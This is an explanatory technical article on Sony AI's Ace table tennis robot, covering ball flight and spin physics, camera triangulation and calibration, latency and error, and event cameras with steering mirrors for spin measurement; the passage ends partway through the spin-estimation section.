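# Sony AI's Ace table tennis robot: how it sees the ball and how its arm is built

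## What Ace is and what table tennis demands of a robot

Ace is a robot that plays competitive table tennis against humans. Peter Dürr and his colleagues at Sony AI, a research company within the Sony group, began work on it in 2020 and described it in the journal *Nature* in April 2026. According to the outline Sony AI (2026) published with the paper, Ace has three parts: sensors that measure the ball's position and spin, a control policy (a program that turns those measurements into movements), and a fast arm with a racket at its end. In April 2025 Ace won three of its five matches against elite players (those with more than ten years of experience) and lost both of its matches against professionals, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). A year later it had beaten most of the professionals it played, including the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano, according to Sony AI's *What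 Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026).

Those matches used standard equipment, whereas many earlier robots played beginners or amateurs, often with modified equipment that limited the ball's speed and spin. Speed and spin are most of what makes the game hard for a machine.

A legal ball is 40 mm across and weighs 2.7 g, according to Table Tennis England's *The Laws of Table Tennis* (2026). The table is 2.74 m long, according to the ITTF's *乒乓球比賽規則* (2026), the Chinese edition of the international federation's laws. A ball at 20 m/s would cover that length in 0.14 s if the air did not slow it. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, say that balls can go faster than 20 m/s and spin at up to 1,000 rad/s, about 160 turns a second. At that spin, a point on the ball's equator moves around the centre at 20 m/s.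 Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, cite a top ball speed of 35 m/s.

Mukai and colleagues also say that the ball often takes less than 0.25 s to fly from one player to the other, but their own timings are slower. They timed two players from a Japanese professional league, and in match rallies the interval between one player's successive shots averaged 1.01 s, with a minimum of 0.67 s. Each interval covers two flights, so even the quickest exchange left about a third of a second per flight. The 0.25 s figure probably describes the hard case, in which the receiver takes a fast ball early and close to the table. A robot still has to cope with such balls, because an opponent who notices that they win points will keep playing them. Conti and colleagues make the same argument about any weakness a skilled player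 can find.

### Spin in the air and at the bounce

A spinning ball deflects the air that flows past it, and the air pushes back on the ball at right angles to its path. This is the Magnus effect. Topspin, where the top of the ball moves forward, makes the ball dip. Backspin holds it up, and spin about a vertical axis curves it left or right. Conti and colleagues write the whole flight as a sum of three forces:

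$$m\mathbf{a} = m\mathbf{g} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_D\,\rho A\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\,\mathbf{v} + C_M\,\rho V\,(\boldsymbol{\omega}\times\mathbf{v})$$

Here $m$ is the ball's mass, $\mathbf{a}$ its acceleration, $\mathbf{v}$ its velocity and $\boldsymbol{\omega}$ its spin, a vector that points along the axis of rotation. $A$ is the area of the ball's cross-section and $V$ its volume. $\mathbf{g}$ is gravity and $\rho$ is the density of air, about 1.2 kg/m³. The term with the minus sign is drag, which acts against the motion and grows with the square of speed. The last term is the Magnus force. The drag and Magnus coefficients, $C_D$ and $C_M$, are dimensionless and have to be measured.

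A table tennis ball is so light that air drag slows it quickly. At 20 m/s, the deceleration is roughly five times the acceleration of gravity, and the ball loses about a fifth of its speed in the first tenth of a second.

The effect of spin is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a player hits a ball horizontally at 13.5 m/s from above the end of the table, with the underside of the ball 0.3 m above the surface. Without spin, the ball travels about 2.9 m before it has fallen 0.3 m, so it misses the far end of the table by some 17 cm. Now add 300 rad/s of topspin. With the coefficients that Conti and colleagues fitted for this speed, $C_M$ is 0.215, and the Magnus force at the start of the flight is

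$$0.215 \times 1.2 \times (3.35\times10^{-5}) \times 300 \times 13.5 \approx 0.035\ \text{N}.$$

Dividing that force by the ball's mass of 2.7 g gives a downward acceleration of about 13 m/s², on top of gravity's 9.8 m/s². The ball clears the net by around 2 cm and lands about 2.1 m out, well inside the table. With the same initial speed and direction, the extra acceleration moves the landing point by roughly 80 cm and turns a lost point into a good attacking shot.

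In this formula, $C_M$ changes with both speed and spin, so the Magnus force is not proportional to spin. At 13.5 m/s the fitted value drops from 0.38 for a ball with hardly any spin to 0.215 at 300 rad/s, and it keeps falling at higher spin. As a result, a ball at this speed actually curves less at 550 rad/s than at 300. *TT4D* (2026), a dataset of matches reconstructed from ordinary video, uses the same equation with a fixed Magnus constant. For the topspin ball above, that constant gives about a third of the force that Sony's fit does, and a landing point some 40 cm further on. If Sony's fit is right, a robot that used the fixed constant would wait for the ball in the wrong place.

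The fit seems reliable, at least over the range of shots in the data. Earlier measurements mostly came from wind tunnels and similar controlled set-ups, a limitation that *SPIN* (2019), an older video dataset, points out. Conti and colleagues used almost 58,000 flights from 277 games that Ace played. The median error along a flight was 8.1 mm with varying coefficients, compared with 15.8 mm for the standard model, which keeps the coefficients constant.

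Spin does not bend the ball's flight if its axis points along the direction of travel, because the cross product $\boldsymbol{\omega}\times\mathbf{v}$ is then zero and so is the Magnus force. Torrente, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm*, call this corkspin. *Towards Ball Spin and Trajectory Analysis in Table Tennis Broadcast Videos* (2025) reports a simulation that set each component of spin in turn to 100 turns a second, and this one had a negligible influence on the trajectory. A camera that tracks only the ball's path therefore provides very little information about it. But the ball is still spinning when it lands, and friction with the table then kicks it sideways.

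Friction at the bounce depends on how the underside of the ball moves relative to the table. For a ball with only topspin or backspin, the basic model that Conti and colleagues start from comes down to

$$v_x' = v_x - \alpha\,(v_x - r\omega), \qquad \alpha = \min\!\left(\tfrac{2}{5},\ \frac{\mu(1+e)\,|v_z|}{|v_x - r\omega|}\right).$$

The forward speed is $v_x$ before the bounce and $v_x'$ after it, $v_z$ is the vertical speed at impact, $r$ is the ball's radius, and $\omega$ is positive for topspin. The bracketed term $v_x - r\omega$ is the speed at which the ball's underside slips over the table. The friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.25, and $e$, the fraction of vertical speed that the ball keeps, is 0.92 in the example below. If friction stops the slip during contact, the ball is rolling when it leaves the table and $\alpha$ is 2/5. Otherwise, it is still sliding.

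When a ball lands at 10 m/s forward and 3 m/s downward, friction can change its forward speed by at most 0.25 × 1.92 × 3, or about 1.4 m/s. With no spin, the underside slips forward, so friction acts backward and the ball leaves at 8.6 m/s. With 750 rad/s of topspin, the surface speed is 15 m/s, so the underside slips backward, friction pushes the ball forward and it leaves at 11.4 m/s. Although the two balls land at the same point with the same velocity, they are about half a metre apart a fifth of a second later. A slow ball with heavy backspin can even bounce back the way it came.

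Spin also matters at a third contact, when the ball hits the racket. Conti and colleagues note that a ball with heavy backspin pushes down on the racket. A player who does not allow for this will hit the ball into the net. So a robot needs to know the ball's spin as well as its position early enough to move.

### Rate, latency and error

A system like this can measure the ball too infrequently, too late or incorrectly, and fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. "Fast and accurate" is therefore too vague a standard for it.

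Rate is how often the system measures. Ace's nine position cameras take 200 images a second, one every 5 ms. A ball at 20 m/s moves 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 m between images, or two and a half ball widths. If the ball hits the racket or the edge of the table between two images, the system has to work out the moment of contact from the images before and after.

Latency is the delay between an event and the output that describes it. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* reports a latency of 10.2 ms for the perception system, during which the same ball moves another 20 cm. If the cameras took 1,000 images a second with the same delay, successive positions would be only 2 cm apart, but each would still be 20 cm out of date. A latency figure means little unless one knows which part of the system it covers. The figure for perception, for example, excludes the time the arm needs to respond.

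Error is the distance between the measured value and the true one at the instant the measurement describes. Torrente and colleagues give the position system a spatial resolution of 3 mm. A position can be accurate to 3 mm for the instant it was measured and still be 20 cm behind the ball's current position.

If the latency is known, a program can compensate for it by applying the flight equation to the last measured position and velocity to compute where the ball is now or will be at the moment of the hit. But forecasting magnifies measurement errors. Suppose two images taken 5 ms apart each misplace the ball by 3 mm, in opposite directions. A speed calculated from that pair alone is off by 6 mm in 5 ms, or 1.2 m/s, and after 100 ms the forecast is off by 12 cm. A real tracker combines many images and does far better, but waiting for them leaves less time to respond, and the robot has perhaps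 a quarter of a second in all. A higher frame rate helps because it supplies more images in the same time.

Hu, Schilling and colleagues (2026) report in *Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation* that Ace's spin sensors produce 750 estimates a second with a latency of 3 ms. A new estimate therefore comes every 1.3 ms, but it describes the ball as it was 3 ms earlier. The rate and latency don't show how accurate the estimates are, so the paper also compares them with a slower, more careful calculation from the same kind of data. They differ from it by 8.8% in the amount of spin and 6.4° in its axis.

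### Why training in simulation needs a predictable arm

A control policy is a rule that takes in the current state of the robot and the ball and puts out the next movement command. Ace's policy for rallies is a neural network, in its 2026 version with about 4.5 million adjustable weights, and nobody wrote its strokes by hand. Serves work differently: an optimisation program plans them in advance and the arm replays them. The rally network came out of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward when they turn out well, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. With a real arm and a real opponent, that much trial and error would be slow, costly and dangerous, so Sony AI ran all of it in a simulator. Bi, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot*, write such a policy as

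$$u_t = \pi(s_t, \hat{X}),$$

where $u_t$ is the command at time $t$, $s_t$ the state of the robot, and $\hat{X}$ a forecast of where the ball is going. In their set-up a separate program makes the forecast. The policy in the *Nature* work learned to anticipate the ball from the sensor measurements themselves, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026).

A policy trained in simulation also learns the simulator's errors. Dürr's team found that their simulator overestimated air drag on very fast balls, so smashes that landed on the simulated table flew long on the real one. Bi and colleagues measured a similar problem by replaying 200 recorded shots from professional players to a policy trained in simulation. The same policy returned 81 shots with forecasts from the simulator's physics and 117 with forecasts from a model trained on real trajectories.

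The arm raises the same difficulty. During training, the policy sends commands to a simulated arm and chooses each one for the movement it produces. The real arm can follow commands imperfectly as long as its errors are predictable. Its joints lag behind their commands, so the racket can be up to a few centimetres from its commanded position at a given instant, as Torrente and colleagues report. If the lag is the same every time, engineers can measure it and build it into the simulator, and the policy learns to send its commands earlier by that amount. The policy could not learn to correct for a lag that changed from one swing to the next, or for a link that flexed and shook differently each time. Mukai and colleagues therefore wanted hardware with a small tracking error and joints whose behaviour a simple model could predict.

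## Locating the ball with nine cameras

Nine cameras around Ace's court take pictures simultaneously, 200 times a second. A computer finds the ball in each picture, works out the line from each camera to the ball, and calculates where those lines meet. The cameras use Sony's IMX273 image sensor and, according to Sony AI, provide the ball's position. Three other units measure its spin using event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures.

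If one of the nine cameras fired 1 ms late, a ball moving at 20 m/s would appear 2 cm further along its path in that camera's image, and the directions from the cameras to the ball would no longer meet. A shared electrical pulse prevents this by triggering all the cameras together. Each millisecond of exposure also blurs the ball over 2 cm, half its width, so exposures have to be short and the lighting strong.

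### Finding the ball in each picture

According to Torrente and colleagues, Ace's cameras detect the ball by its colour and shape. Kreiser, Aydin and colleagues (2026) describe such a method step by step in *1000 Rallies*. They used it in a Sony AI laboratory where 14 cameras with the same sensor as Ace's recorded matches, also at 200 images a second. Ace's version is probably very similar.

The program blurs the picture slightly to suppress noise and describes each pixel by its hue, saturation and brightness. An orange ball gets darker when it flies into a dim part of the court, but its hue changes much less, so the program uses hue to find orange pixels. It keeps only those that have changed since an earlier picture, which removes orange objects that are standing still. Then it groups neighbouring pixels into blobs, discards any that are not round enough, and draws the smallest circle that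 encloses each of the others. It discards circles that are too big or too small to be a 40 mm ball and passes only the centre of the remaining circle, a pair of pixel coordinates, to the next stage.

None of this needs a neural network. Kreiser and colleagues attribute the speed of Ace's perception to its use of colour, but the method depends on an orange ball. Mukai and colleagues write that the position computer works with an "FPGA camera system". An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task, and it can process a picture while the pixels are still arriving. The FPGA probably does part of the detection.

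### From pixels to a point in space

For camera number $i$, the projection equation links the ball's position in the room to its position in the picture:

$$\lambda_i \begin{pmatrix} u_i \\ v_i \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = K_i\,(R_i\mathbf{X} + \mathbf{t}_i), \qquad K_i = \begin{pmatrix} f_i & 0 & a_i \\ 0 & f_i & b_i \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ is the ball's position relative to the centre of the table surface. The rotation $R_i$ and the shift $\mathbf{t}_i$ convert it into the coordinates of camera $i$. The matrix $K_i$ holds the focal length $f_i$, in pixels, and the image centre $(a_i, b_i)$. The detected ball is at pixel $(u_i, v_i)$, and $\lambda_i$ is the ball's distance from the camera along the viewing axis.

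A single picture gives $u_i$ and $v_i$ but not $\lambda_i$. In principle, the program could estimate the ball's distance from its apparent size, but not accurately enough. With a focal length of 850 pixels, which Kreiser and colleagues give for their event cameras, a ball 3 m away is about 11 pixels wide. If the program misjudges that width by one pixel, the distance is wrong by about 25 cm.

A second camera solves the problem, because the ball must lie on both lines of sight. Measurement errors mean that the lines never quite meet, so the usual approach is to look for the point that fits all the pictures best:

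$$\hat{\mathbf{X}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{X}} \sum_i \left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} u_i \\ v_i \end{pmatrix} - \pi_i(\mathbf{X}) \right\rVert^2$$

The function $\pi_i(\mathbf{X})$ is the pixel at which camera $i$ should see a ball at $\mathbf{X}$, according to the projection equation. The sum runs over all cameras that found the ball. A program solves this by improving a first guess, and a good first guess is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the lines of sight. There is a direct formula for that point:

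$$\mathbf{X}_0 = \Big(\sum_i M_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i M_i\,\mathbf{C}_i, \qquad M_i = I - \mathbf{d}_i\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}$$

The vector $\mathbf{C}_i$ is the position of camera $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a vector of length 1 that points from the camera towards the ball, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by $M_i$ removes its component along the line of sight, which the camera can't measure. If one camera looks horizontally along the table and another looks horizontally across it, the formula takes the ball's sideways position from the first camera, its position along the table from the second, and its height from the average of the two.

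The placement of the cameras affects the error a great deal. Take two cameras side by side, a distance $B$ apart, looking in the same direction at a ball at distance $Z$. Its positions in the two pictures differ by $s = fB/Z$ pixels, so a small error $\delta s$ in that difference changes the calculated distance by

$$\delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{fB}\,\delta s.$$

With a focal length $f$ of 850 pixels, a distance $Z$ of 3 m, a camera spacing $B$ of 1 m and an error of 0.75 pixels, the estimated distance is off by 8 mm. At 6 m the error is four times as large, 32 mm. If the cameras are 3 m apart instead of 1 m, the error at 3 m falls to 2.6 mm. Kreiser and colleagues convert 0.75 pixels into 8 mm with a formula that leaves out $B$, which amounts to assuming a spacing of 1 m. Cameras at the corners of a court are further apart, so the 8 mm estimate is probably too high.

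Moving two cameras farther apart improves accuracy until their lines of sight cross at a right angle. Beyond that, the cameras increasingly face each other, and the ball's position along the line between them becomes uncertain. Placing cameras on several sides of the court avoids this weakness, since each can accurately measure directions that others can't. More cameras also average out random errors. If all nine were equally good and their errors independent, the error would be a little under half that of two.

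### Calibration

The equations give the right answer only if $K_i$, $R_i$ and $\mathbf{t}_i$ are right for every camera. To find these values, engineers hold up a pattern of known dimensions in many positions, and a program adjusts the values until the projection equation reproduces the pictures. The program also corrects for the way real lenses bend straight lines. The remaining mismatch, measured in pixels, is called the reprojection error. If a camera's assumed orientation is off by only a thousandth of a radian (0.06°), its line of sight misses a ball 3 m away by 3 mm.

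A flat calibration board is hard to use on a large court because its pattern faces one way, so cameras on opposite sides of the table can't see it at the same time. Kreiser and colleagues used a program called Kalibr to calibrate their cameras in overlapping groups. This works, but small errors can add up from one group to the next.

Ziegler, Gossard and colleagues (2023) took a different approach in *A multi-modal table tennis robot system*, carried out at the University of Tübingen with funding from Sony AI. They placed their cameras 3 to 5 m apart and calibrated them with a wand carrying blinking lights inside opaque spheres, which cameras can see from different sides. The average reprojection error of their four frame cameras was between 0.32 and 0.40 pixels. Kalibr with a board of printed circles gave lower errors, 0.16 to 0.31 pixels, but the wand was faster and easier to use. For the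 lens in the example above, 0.3 pixels corresponds to about 1 mm at a distance of 3 m.

The cameras' coordinates must also agree with the arm's, or the racket will go to the wrong place even when the ball's position is right. Torrente and colleagues ran 100 planned serves on the real arm without human fine-tuning. Of the 46 that failed, they attributed 13 to calibration-related mismatches, some of which made the ball hit the racket's edge. They suspect small errors in the model of the arm rather than in the cameras.

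### When a player or the arm is in the way

*Whole Body Model Predictive Control for Spin-Aware Quadrupedal Table Tennis* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that relies on only two cameras, mounted on the ceiling at opposite ends of the table. They take 165 pictures a second, and detection takes about 4 ms. This setup is simple and quick, but it loses the ball's position whenever anything blocks either view, whereas Ace needs a clear view from any two of its nine cameras.

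Suppose that each camera fails to see the ball in 20% of its pictures, independently of the others. At least two cameras must see the ball to locate it, so a pair would fail 36% of the time, and nine cameras would fail only about once in 50,000 times. The true advantage is smaller because real blockages aren't independent. A player who leans over the table can hide the ball from several cameras at once. The advantage also depends on where the cameras are. Kreiser and colleagues found that three event cameras covered the court about as well as four if the third stood beside the middle of the table rather than at a corner.

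Extra cameras also help the program catch mistakes. With only two, it can match an orange patch on a shirt in one picture with the ball in the other and compute a false point in mid-air. If that point were real, the ball would also appear at a predictable pixel in a third camera's picture, so the program can reject the point if no ball is there.

### What 3 mm and 10.2 ms measure

Torrente and colleagues give 3 mm as Ace's spatial resolution, while Kreiser and colleagues give 3 mm as the average position error in their 14-camera laboratory. Resolution is the smallest difference a system can distinguish, so a system could distinguish steps of 1 mm and still place every ball 3 mm too far left. It seems safest to read Ace's 3 mm as an average error too. Individual errors can be larger, particularly when the ball is far from the cameras or few of them can see it.

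Much of the 3 mm error is probably the same for neighbouring positions, as it would be if it came from calibration. Kreiser and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each free flight and found that the measured positions differed from it by less than 1 mm along each axis. If the error were random scatter from one picture to the next, the difference would be about 1.7 mm.

Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* reports a perception latency of 10.2 ms, the time from taking a picture to having a usable ball position. The cameras take two more pictures in that time, but Ace still gets 200 positions a second because the processing steps for successive pictures overlap. Each position is about 10 ms old when it arrives and about 15 ms old just before the next one replaces it. If the ball is moving at 20 m/s, the latest position is therefore 20 to 30 cm behind it.

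According to Sony AI, the engineers reduced the latency of ball detection from about 10 ms to 8.5 ms for the 2026 matches against professionals and left much of the perception system unchanged. A ball moving at 20 m/s travels 3 cm in the 1.5 ms saved.

### Getting speed from positions

The speed error of 1.2 m/s calculated earlier, from two positions 5 ms apart, was a worst case in which the two 3 mm errors pointed in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, they combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so the distance between the two positions has an error of $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$ mm. The speed error is

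$$\frac{4.2\ \text{mm}}{5\ \text{ms}} \approx 0.85\ \text{m/s}.$$

After 100 ms the forecast is off by 8.5 cm, more than half the width of a racket. More positions help a lot. If a program fits a straight line through $n$ positions taken at intervals $\Delta t$, each with error $\sigma$, the speed error is

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma}{\Delta t}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}.$$

| Positions used | Time they span | Speed error | Resulting forecast error after 100 ms |
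|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 ms | 0.85 m/s | 8.5 cm |
| 3 | 10 ms | 0.42 m/s | 4.2 cm |
| 5 | 20 ms | 0.19 m/s | 1.9 cm |
| 10 | 45 ms | 0.07 m/s | 0.7 cm |

Ten positions give a speed estimate over twelve times more accurate than two, but they take 45 ms to collect, a large part of the quarter of a second that a fast ball allows. Drag also slows a 20 m/s ball by about 2 m/s in that time, which makes a straight-line fit inaccurate, so a good tracker fits the flight equation instead. If neighbouring positions share most of their error, as the smooth curves suggest, the real speed errors are smaller than those in the table, because subtracting one position from another cancels the shared error.

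Kreiser and colleagues used a Kalman filter, a program that predicts the ball's next position from the flight equation and corrects its estimate with each new measurement. After 6 to 20 ms of frame-camera data, it predicted where the ball would bounce 50 to 200 ms later, with an error of 1.8 cm. This is a best case, because the input had already been smoothed and the error was measured against the same data. In Ace, the control policy itself learned to combine the measurements.

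### A system with event cameras only

An alternative is to measure position with event cameras as well. *An Event-Based Perception Pipeline for a Table Tennis Robot* (Ziegler, Gossard and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built again with partial funding from Sony AI, which has two event cameras on the ceiling. One part of the program maintains a grey image of recent events. Each new event sets its own pixel to full brightness and dims the pixels around it by about 11%, which keeps the outline of the ball sharp whether it is fast or slow. Another part repeatedly searches this image for a circle, as fast as it can. The first search covers the whole image and takes 0.66 ms, while later searches take 0.09 ms because they cover only a small window around the last position.

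The system produced 4,136 position updates a second, compared with 149 for an earlier frame-camera system from the same university. The average error was almost identical, at 1.34 pixels against 1.32. With the lens and distance used earlier, 1.34 pixels would be about 5 mm sideways, but Ziegler and colleagues did not measure the error in millimetres. Their forecasts of the ball's flight improved sooner than those of the frame-camera system and stayed better for most of the flight, partly because of where the cameras stood, as they acknowledge. The tests did not include a robot, and the balls came from a ball gun set to 4 m/s.

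When Kreiser and colleagues tried the method on recordings of real matches, it failed to find the ball at the start of 64% of the trajectories, and in the rest its error rose to 3.03 pixels. Event cameras react to anything that moves, which in a match includes both players, whereas the original test recordings had nobody in them.

Kreiser and colleagues replaced the circle search with a neural network trained on match recordings, which reduced the error to 0.75 pixels. With three event cameras, the system ran at 400 updates a second and guided an industrial arm, which returned all 35 balls from a ball cannon and 75% of the balls in rallies with people. But its forecasts of the bounce were off by 7.7 cm, compared with 1.8 cm in the best case for frame cameras, even though it used spin measurements from the frame cameras.

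### Why Ace kept frame cameras for position

Sony AI probably chose frame cameras partly because of timing. It started on Ace in 2020, and Ziegler and colleagues presented what they described as the first real-time event-only system for table tennis in 2025, the year of Ace's first official matches. Frame cameras also record colour, which separates an orange ball from a moving player with very little computation, whereas an event camera needs a trained network to do it.

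Event cameras are also not clearly faster when the whole process is timed. The sensor responds within microseconds, but Kreiser and colleagues' system took up to 12.5 ms to produce a position, slightly longer than Ace's 10.2 ms. Moving data over USB took up to 6 ms of that, and triangulation only 0.8 ms. The system also slowed from 400 to 300 updates a second when they added a fourth camera. Ace needs many views to keep sight of the ball, and nine event cameras would presumably slow the system further.

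Ace's 200 positions a second may be fewer than ideal. Kreiser and colleagues simulated event-camera rates from 100 to 1,000 a second and found that forecasts of the bounce improved up to about 400, with little gain after that. Faster frame cameras, or a few event cameras alongside the existing nine, might give Ace a better forecast early in the ball's flight, when it has only a few positions to work from.

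## Measuring spin with event cameras and moving mirrors

A ball spinning at 1,000 rad/s turns by 5 rad, about 0.8 of a revolution, in the 5 ms between two images from Ace's position cameras. The images show how the ball is oriented at each end of that interval but not how it got from one orientation to the other. If the ball seems to have turned by an angle $\theta$ in a time $\Delta t$, its spin could be any of

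$$\omega = \frac{\theta + 2\pi k}{\Delta t}, \qquad k = 0, \pm 1, \pm 2, \ldots$$

The direction of spin becomes ambiguous once the ball turns more than half a revolution between images. At 200 images a second, that happens above π/0.005, or about 628 rad/s, which is well within the range of professional play. For example, a ball with 1,000 rad/s of topspin turns about 0.8 of a revolution between images, which looks the same as turning 0.2 backwards. A program that assumed the smallest possible turn would mistake this for 257 rad/s of backspin.

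Blur also makes spin harder to measure. At 1,000 rad/s, the ball's surface moves at 20 m/s relative to its centre, so a 0.25 ms exposure smears a mark on it over 5 mm. A match ball also has only one printed logo, which faces away from any given camera about half the time. Through the wide-angle lens in the earlier example, a ball 3 m away is only 11 pixels across.

Sony AI's researchers can measure spin with frame cameras if they add marks to the ball. Kreiser and colleagues use a 3D-printed stencil to apply a known pattern of dots, find the dots in each image, and calculate the rotation between one image and the next. Bi and colleagues, who also use dotted balls, report an average error of about 5% of the spin. That is accurate enough for collecting training data, but official matches don't allow dotted balls, so Ace has to track the logo instead. Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding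 robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) lists following the logo among the robot's "non-human attributes". But Tebbe, Klamt and colleagues (2019), in *Spin Detection in Robotic Table Tennis*, mention professionals with eyesight good enough to see the logo move, although players mostly judge spin from the opponent's stroke.

### Earlier attempts with frame cameras

Tebbe and colleagues at the University of Tübingen mounted a frame camera above the table and ran it at 380 images a second, a rate it could reach only by reading out a third of its rows. At that rate, the direction of spin is unambiguous up to about 1,190 rad/s. Their program found the logo in each image and calculated its position on the ball's surface. The logo on a spinning ball moves in a circle, so the program fitted a plane through 10 to 30 successive positions. The spin axis is perpendicular to that plane, and the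 angle between successive positions gives the spin rate.

The researchers compared the logo methods with one that doesn't need to see the logo. Spin bends the ball's flight through the Magnus force, so a program can estimate the spin from the curve of the path. A ball machine fired 450 shots at nine settings. Nobody knew the true spins, so the researchers checked how often each method assigned a shot to the right setting. The flight-path method was right 88% of the time and the best logo method 87%. With strong sidespin, the logo methods dropped to between 60% and 68%, because the logo was often on top of the ball, directly under the camera, and rotated in place. The flight-path method had trouble distinguishing medium from strong backspin.

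Tebbe and colleagues chose the flight-path method for their robot, partly because it needed no extra camera. Compared with ignoring spin, it reduced the error in the predicted bounce point from 34 cm to 9 cm for the strongest topspin shots.

Sony AI's later measurements show why estimating spin from the curve of the ball's flight would not be enough for Ace. Tebbe and colleagues used a constant Magnus coefficient, so a stronger curve always meant more spin. But in the fit by Conti and colleagues, the Magnus force on a ball at 13.5 m/s is the same with 200 rad/s of topspin as with 484 rad/s. Two such balls would fly almost identically, then come off a racket in very different directions. The method would also largely miss corkspin, and it needs data from a good part of the flight to measure the curve.

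### What an event camera records

Each pixel of an event camera works on its own. It remembers the brightness $I(t_0)$ at which it last sent a signal, and it sends another as soon as the brightness has changed enough:

$$\left|\ln I(t) - \ln I(t_0)\right| \ge C$$

The signal, called an event, consists of the pixel's coordinates, the time, and the polarity (whether the pixel became brighter or darker). A pixel sends nothing if its brightness doesn't change. Because the pixel measures brightness on a logarithmic scale, it responds to relative changes, so a dark logo on a light ball produces similar events in bright light and in shade.

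Ace's event cameras use Sony's IMX636 sensor. Its data sheet, Sony Semiconductor Solutions' *IMX636-AAMR-C* (2025), lists 1280 × 720 pixels and a typical threshold $C$ of 25%, so a pixel produces an event when the light on it becomes roughly a quarter brighter or darker. The sensor responds within 100 µs at 1,000 lux, which is strong indoor lighting, but can take 1,000 µs at 5 lux. A ball spinning at 1,000 rad/s turns 5.7° in 100 µs. A delay that is the same for all events does not distort the measured spin, which depends only on the time between events.

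As the edge of the logo moves across the ball, it triggers one pixel after another, producing an almost continuous trail of precisely timed points. While the logo faces the camera, there is no gap between images in which the ball could turn unseen.

An early real-time attempt shows that an event camera alone does not guarantee accurate spin measurements. In *Table tennis ball spin estimation with an event camera* (2024), which Sony AI funded, Gossard, Krismer and colleagues mounted an event camera about 2 m above a table, with a lens wide enough to cover the table's full width. Their program kept only the events inside the ball's outline, estimated how fast the logo was moving across the picture (its optical flow), and calculated the spin from that. On 20 shots from a ball machine, the mean error was 10.7 turns a second (67 rad/s) in spin rate and 32.9° in spin axis. The older frame-camera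 method of Tebbe and colleagues did slightly better on the same shots, with errors of 8.8 turns a second and 26.6°.

One cause was the ball's small size in the image. With that lens, a ball 2 m away is about 33 pixels across. Gossard and colleagues drew lines of different widths on blank balls and found that a 1.4 mm line gave enough events but a 0.8 mm line did not. Those widths correspond to about 1.2 and 0.7 pixels, so the program apparently needed logo lines at least a pixel wide. The ball's flight caused a second difficulty, because flying balls produced fewer events than balls spinning in place. The bright front edge of a flying ball triggers each pixel just before the logo arrives, and the researchers suspect that the pixel then responds more slowly to the darker logo.

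The program also had little time to measure the spin. In tests with the ball on a motorised spinner, its mean error was at most 8.4 turns a second when it could watch the ball for 100 ms, and below one for some logo positions. With only 10 ms, the mean error rose to between 22 and 33 turns a second.

### Aiming a telephoto lens with mirrors

Ace's three gaze control systems magnify the ball and hold it nearly still in the picture. Each has an event camera behind a 50 mm telephoto lens, with two small mirrors in front to steer the view. One mirror moves the view left and right, and the other moves it up and down. At 3 m, the lens makes the ball about 137 pixels wide instead of 11, so a 0.8 mm line covers almost three pixels. The camera reads out only the central 320 × 320 pixels, because the whole sensor could produce more events than the connection can carry.

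The magnification narrows the field of view to just 1.8°. At 3 m that is 9 cm, a little over two ball widths, and a ball crossing it at 20 m/s would carry its centre from the middle of the picture to the edge in 2.3 ms. Turning a whole camera that fast would be hard, but the mirrors are so light that they can make a small movement in 0.4 ms. Hu and colleagues also measured a sustained speed of 142.5 rad/s. Since turning a mirror turns the line of sight by twice the angle, the view could in principle follow an object 3 m away moving sideways at 855 m/s, far faster than any table tennis ball. The quick response matters more than this top speed, because the ball changes direction abruptly at every hit and bounce.

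A telephoto lens also keeps only a small range of distances in focus, and the ball's distance from each unit changes constantly. The lens therefore contains a liquid-filled element whose focusing power changes with an electrical signal. It responds in about 3 ms, during which a ball approaching at 20 m/s travels 6 cm.

The nine frame cameras supply the ball positions used to aim each unit. In Hu and colleagues' tests, these positions arrived 7.5 ms late, long enough for a fast ball to leave the 9 cm field of view. A program therefore aims the mirrors at the ball's predicted position and turns them in small steps between position measurements. For a bounce on the table, it calculates the new path in advance from the ball's velocity and measured spin. The direction of a hit can't be known in advance, so after a hit the program restarts its prediction from the next few positions.

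The prediction is never perfect, so the unit also corrects itself from its own picture. A neural network finds the ball among the events of the last 5 ms. If the ball is $\Delta u$ pixels to the right of the centre and $\Delta v$ pixels below it, the program shifts its estimate of the ball's position by

$$\Delta\mathbf{p} = z\,R^{-1}K^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}\Delta u\\ \Delta v\\ 1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $z$ is the distance to the ball, $K$ describes the lens, and $R$ is the direction of view. At 3 m, an offset of 30 pixels corresponds to a position error of about 9 mm. If the network can't find the ball at all, the program discards its estimate and begins again with new positions from the frame cameras.

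This correction makes the system tolerant of poor position data. Hu and colleagues found that two ordinary cameras 30 cm apart could guide a unit to a ball between 3 and 20 m away without noticeably worse tracking, so Ace's nine cameras are more than the mirrors need, at least while the ball is in plain view. Apart from two 3D-printed mounts, the hardware is commercially available. Researchers had combined mirrors of this kind with frame cameras for high-speed filming since about 2011.

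### From events to spin

The moving mirrors keep the ball nearly still in the event camera's view, so the events it records come mainly from the ball's rotation. Hu and colleagues use a slow, accurate method of measuring spin from these events to train a second one that is fast enough for a match.

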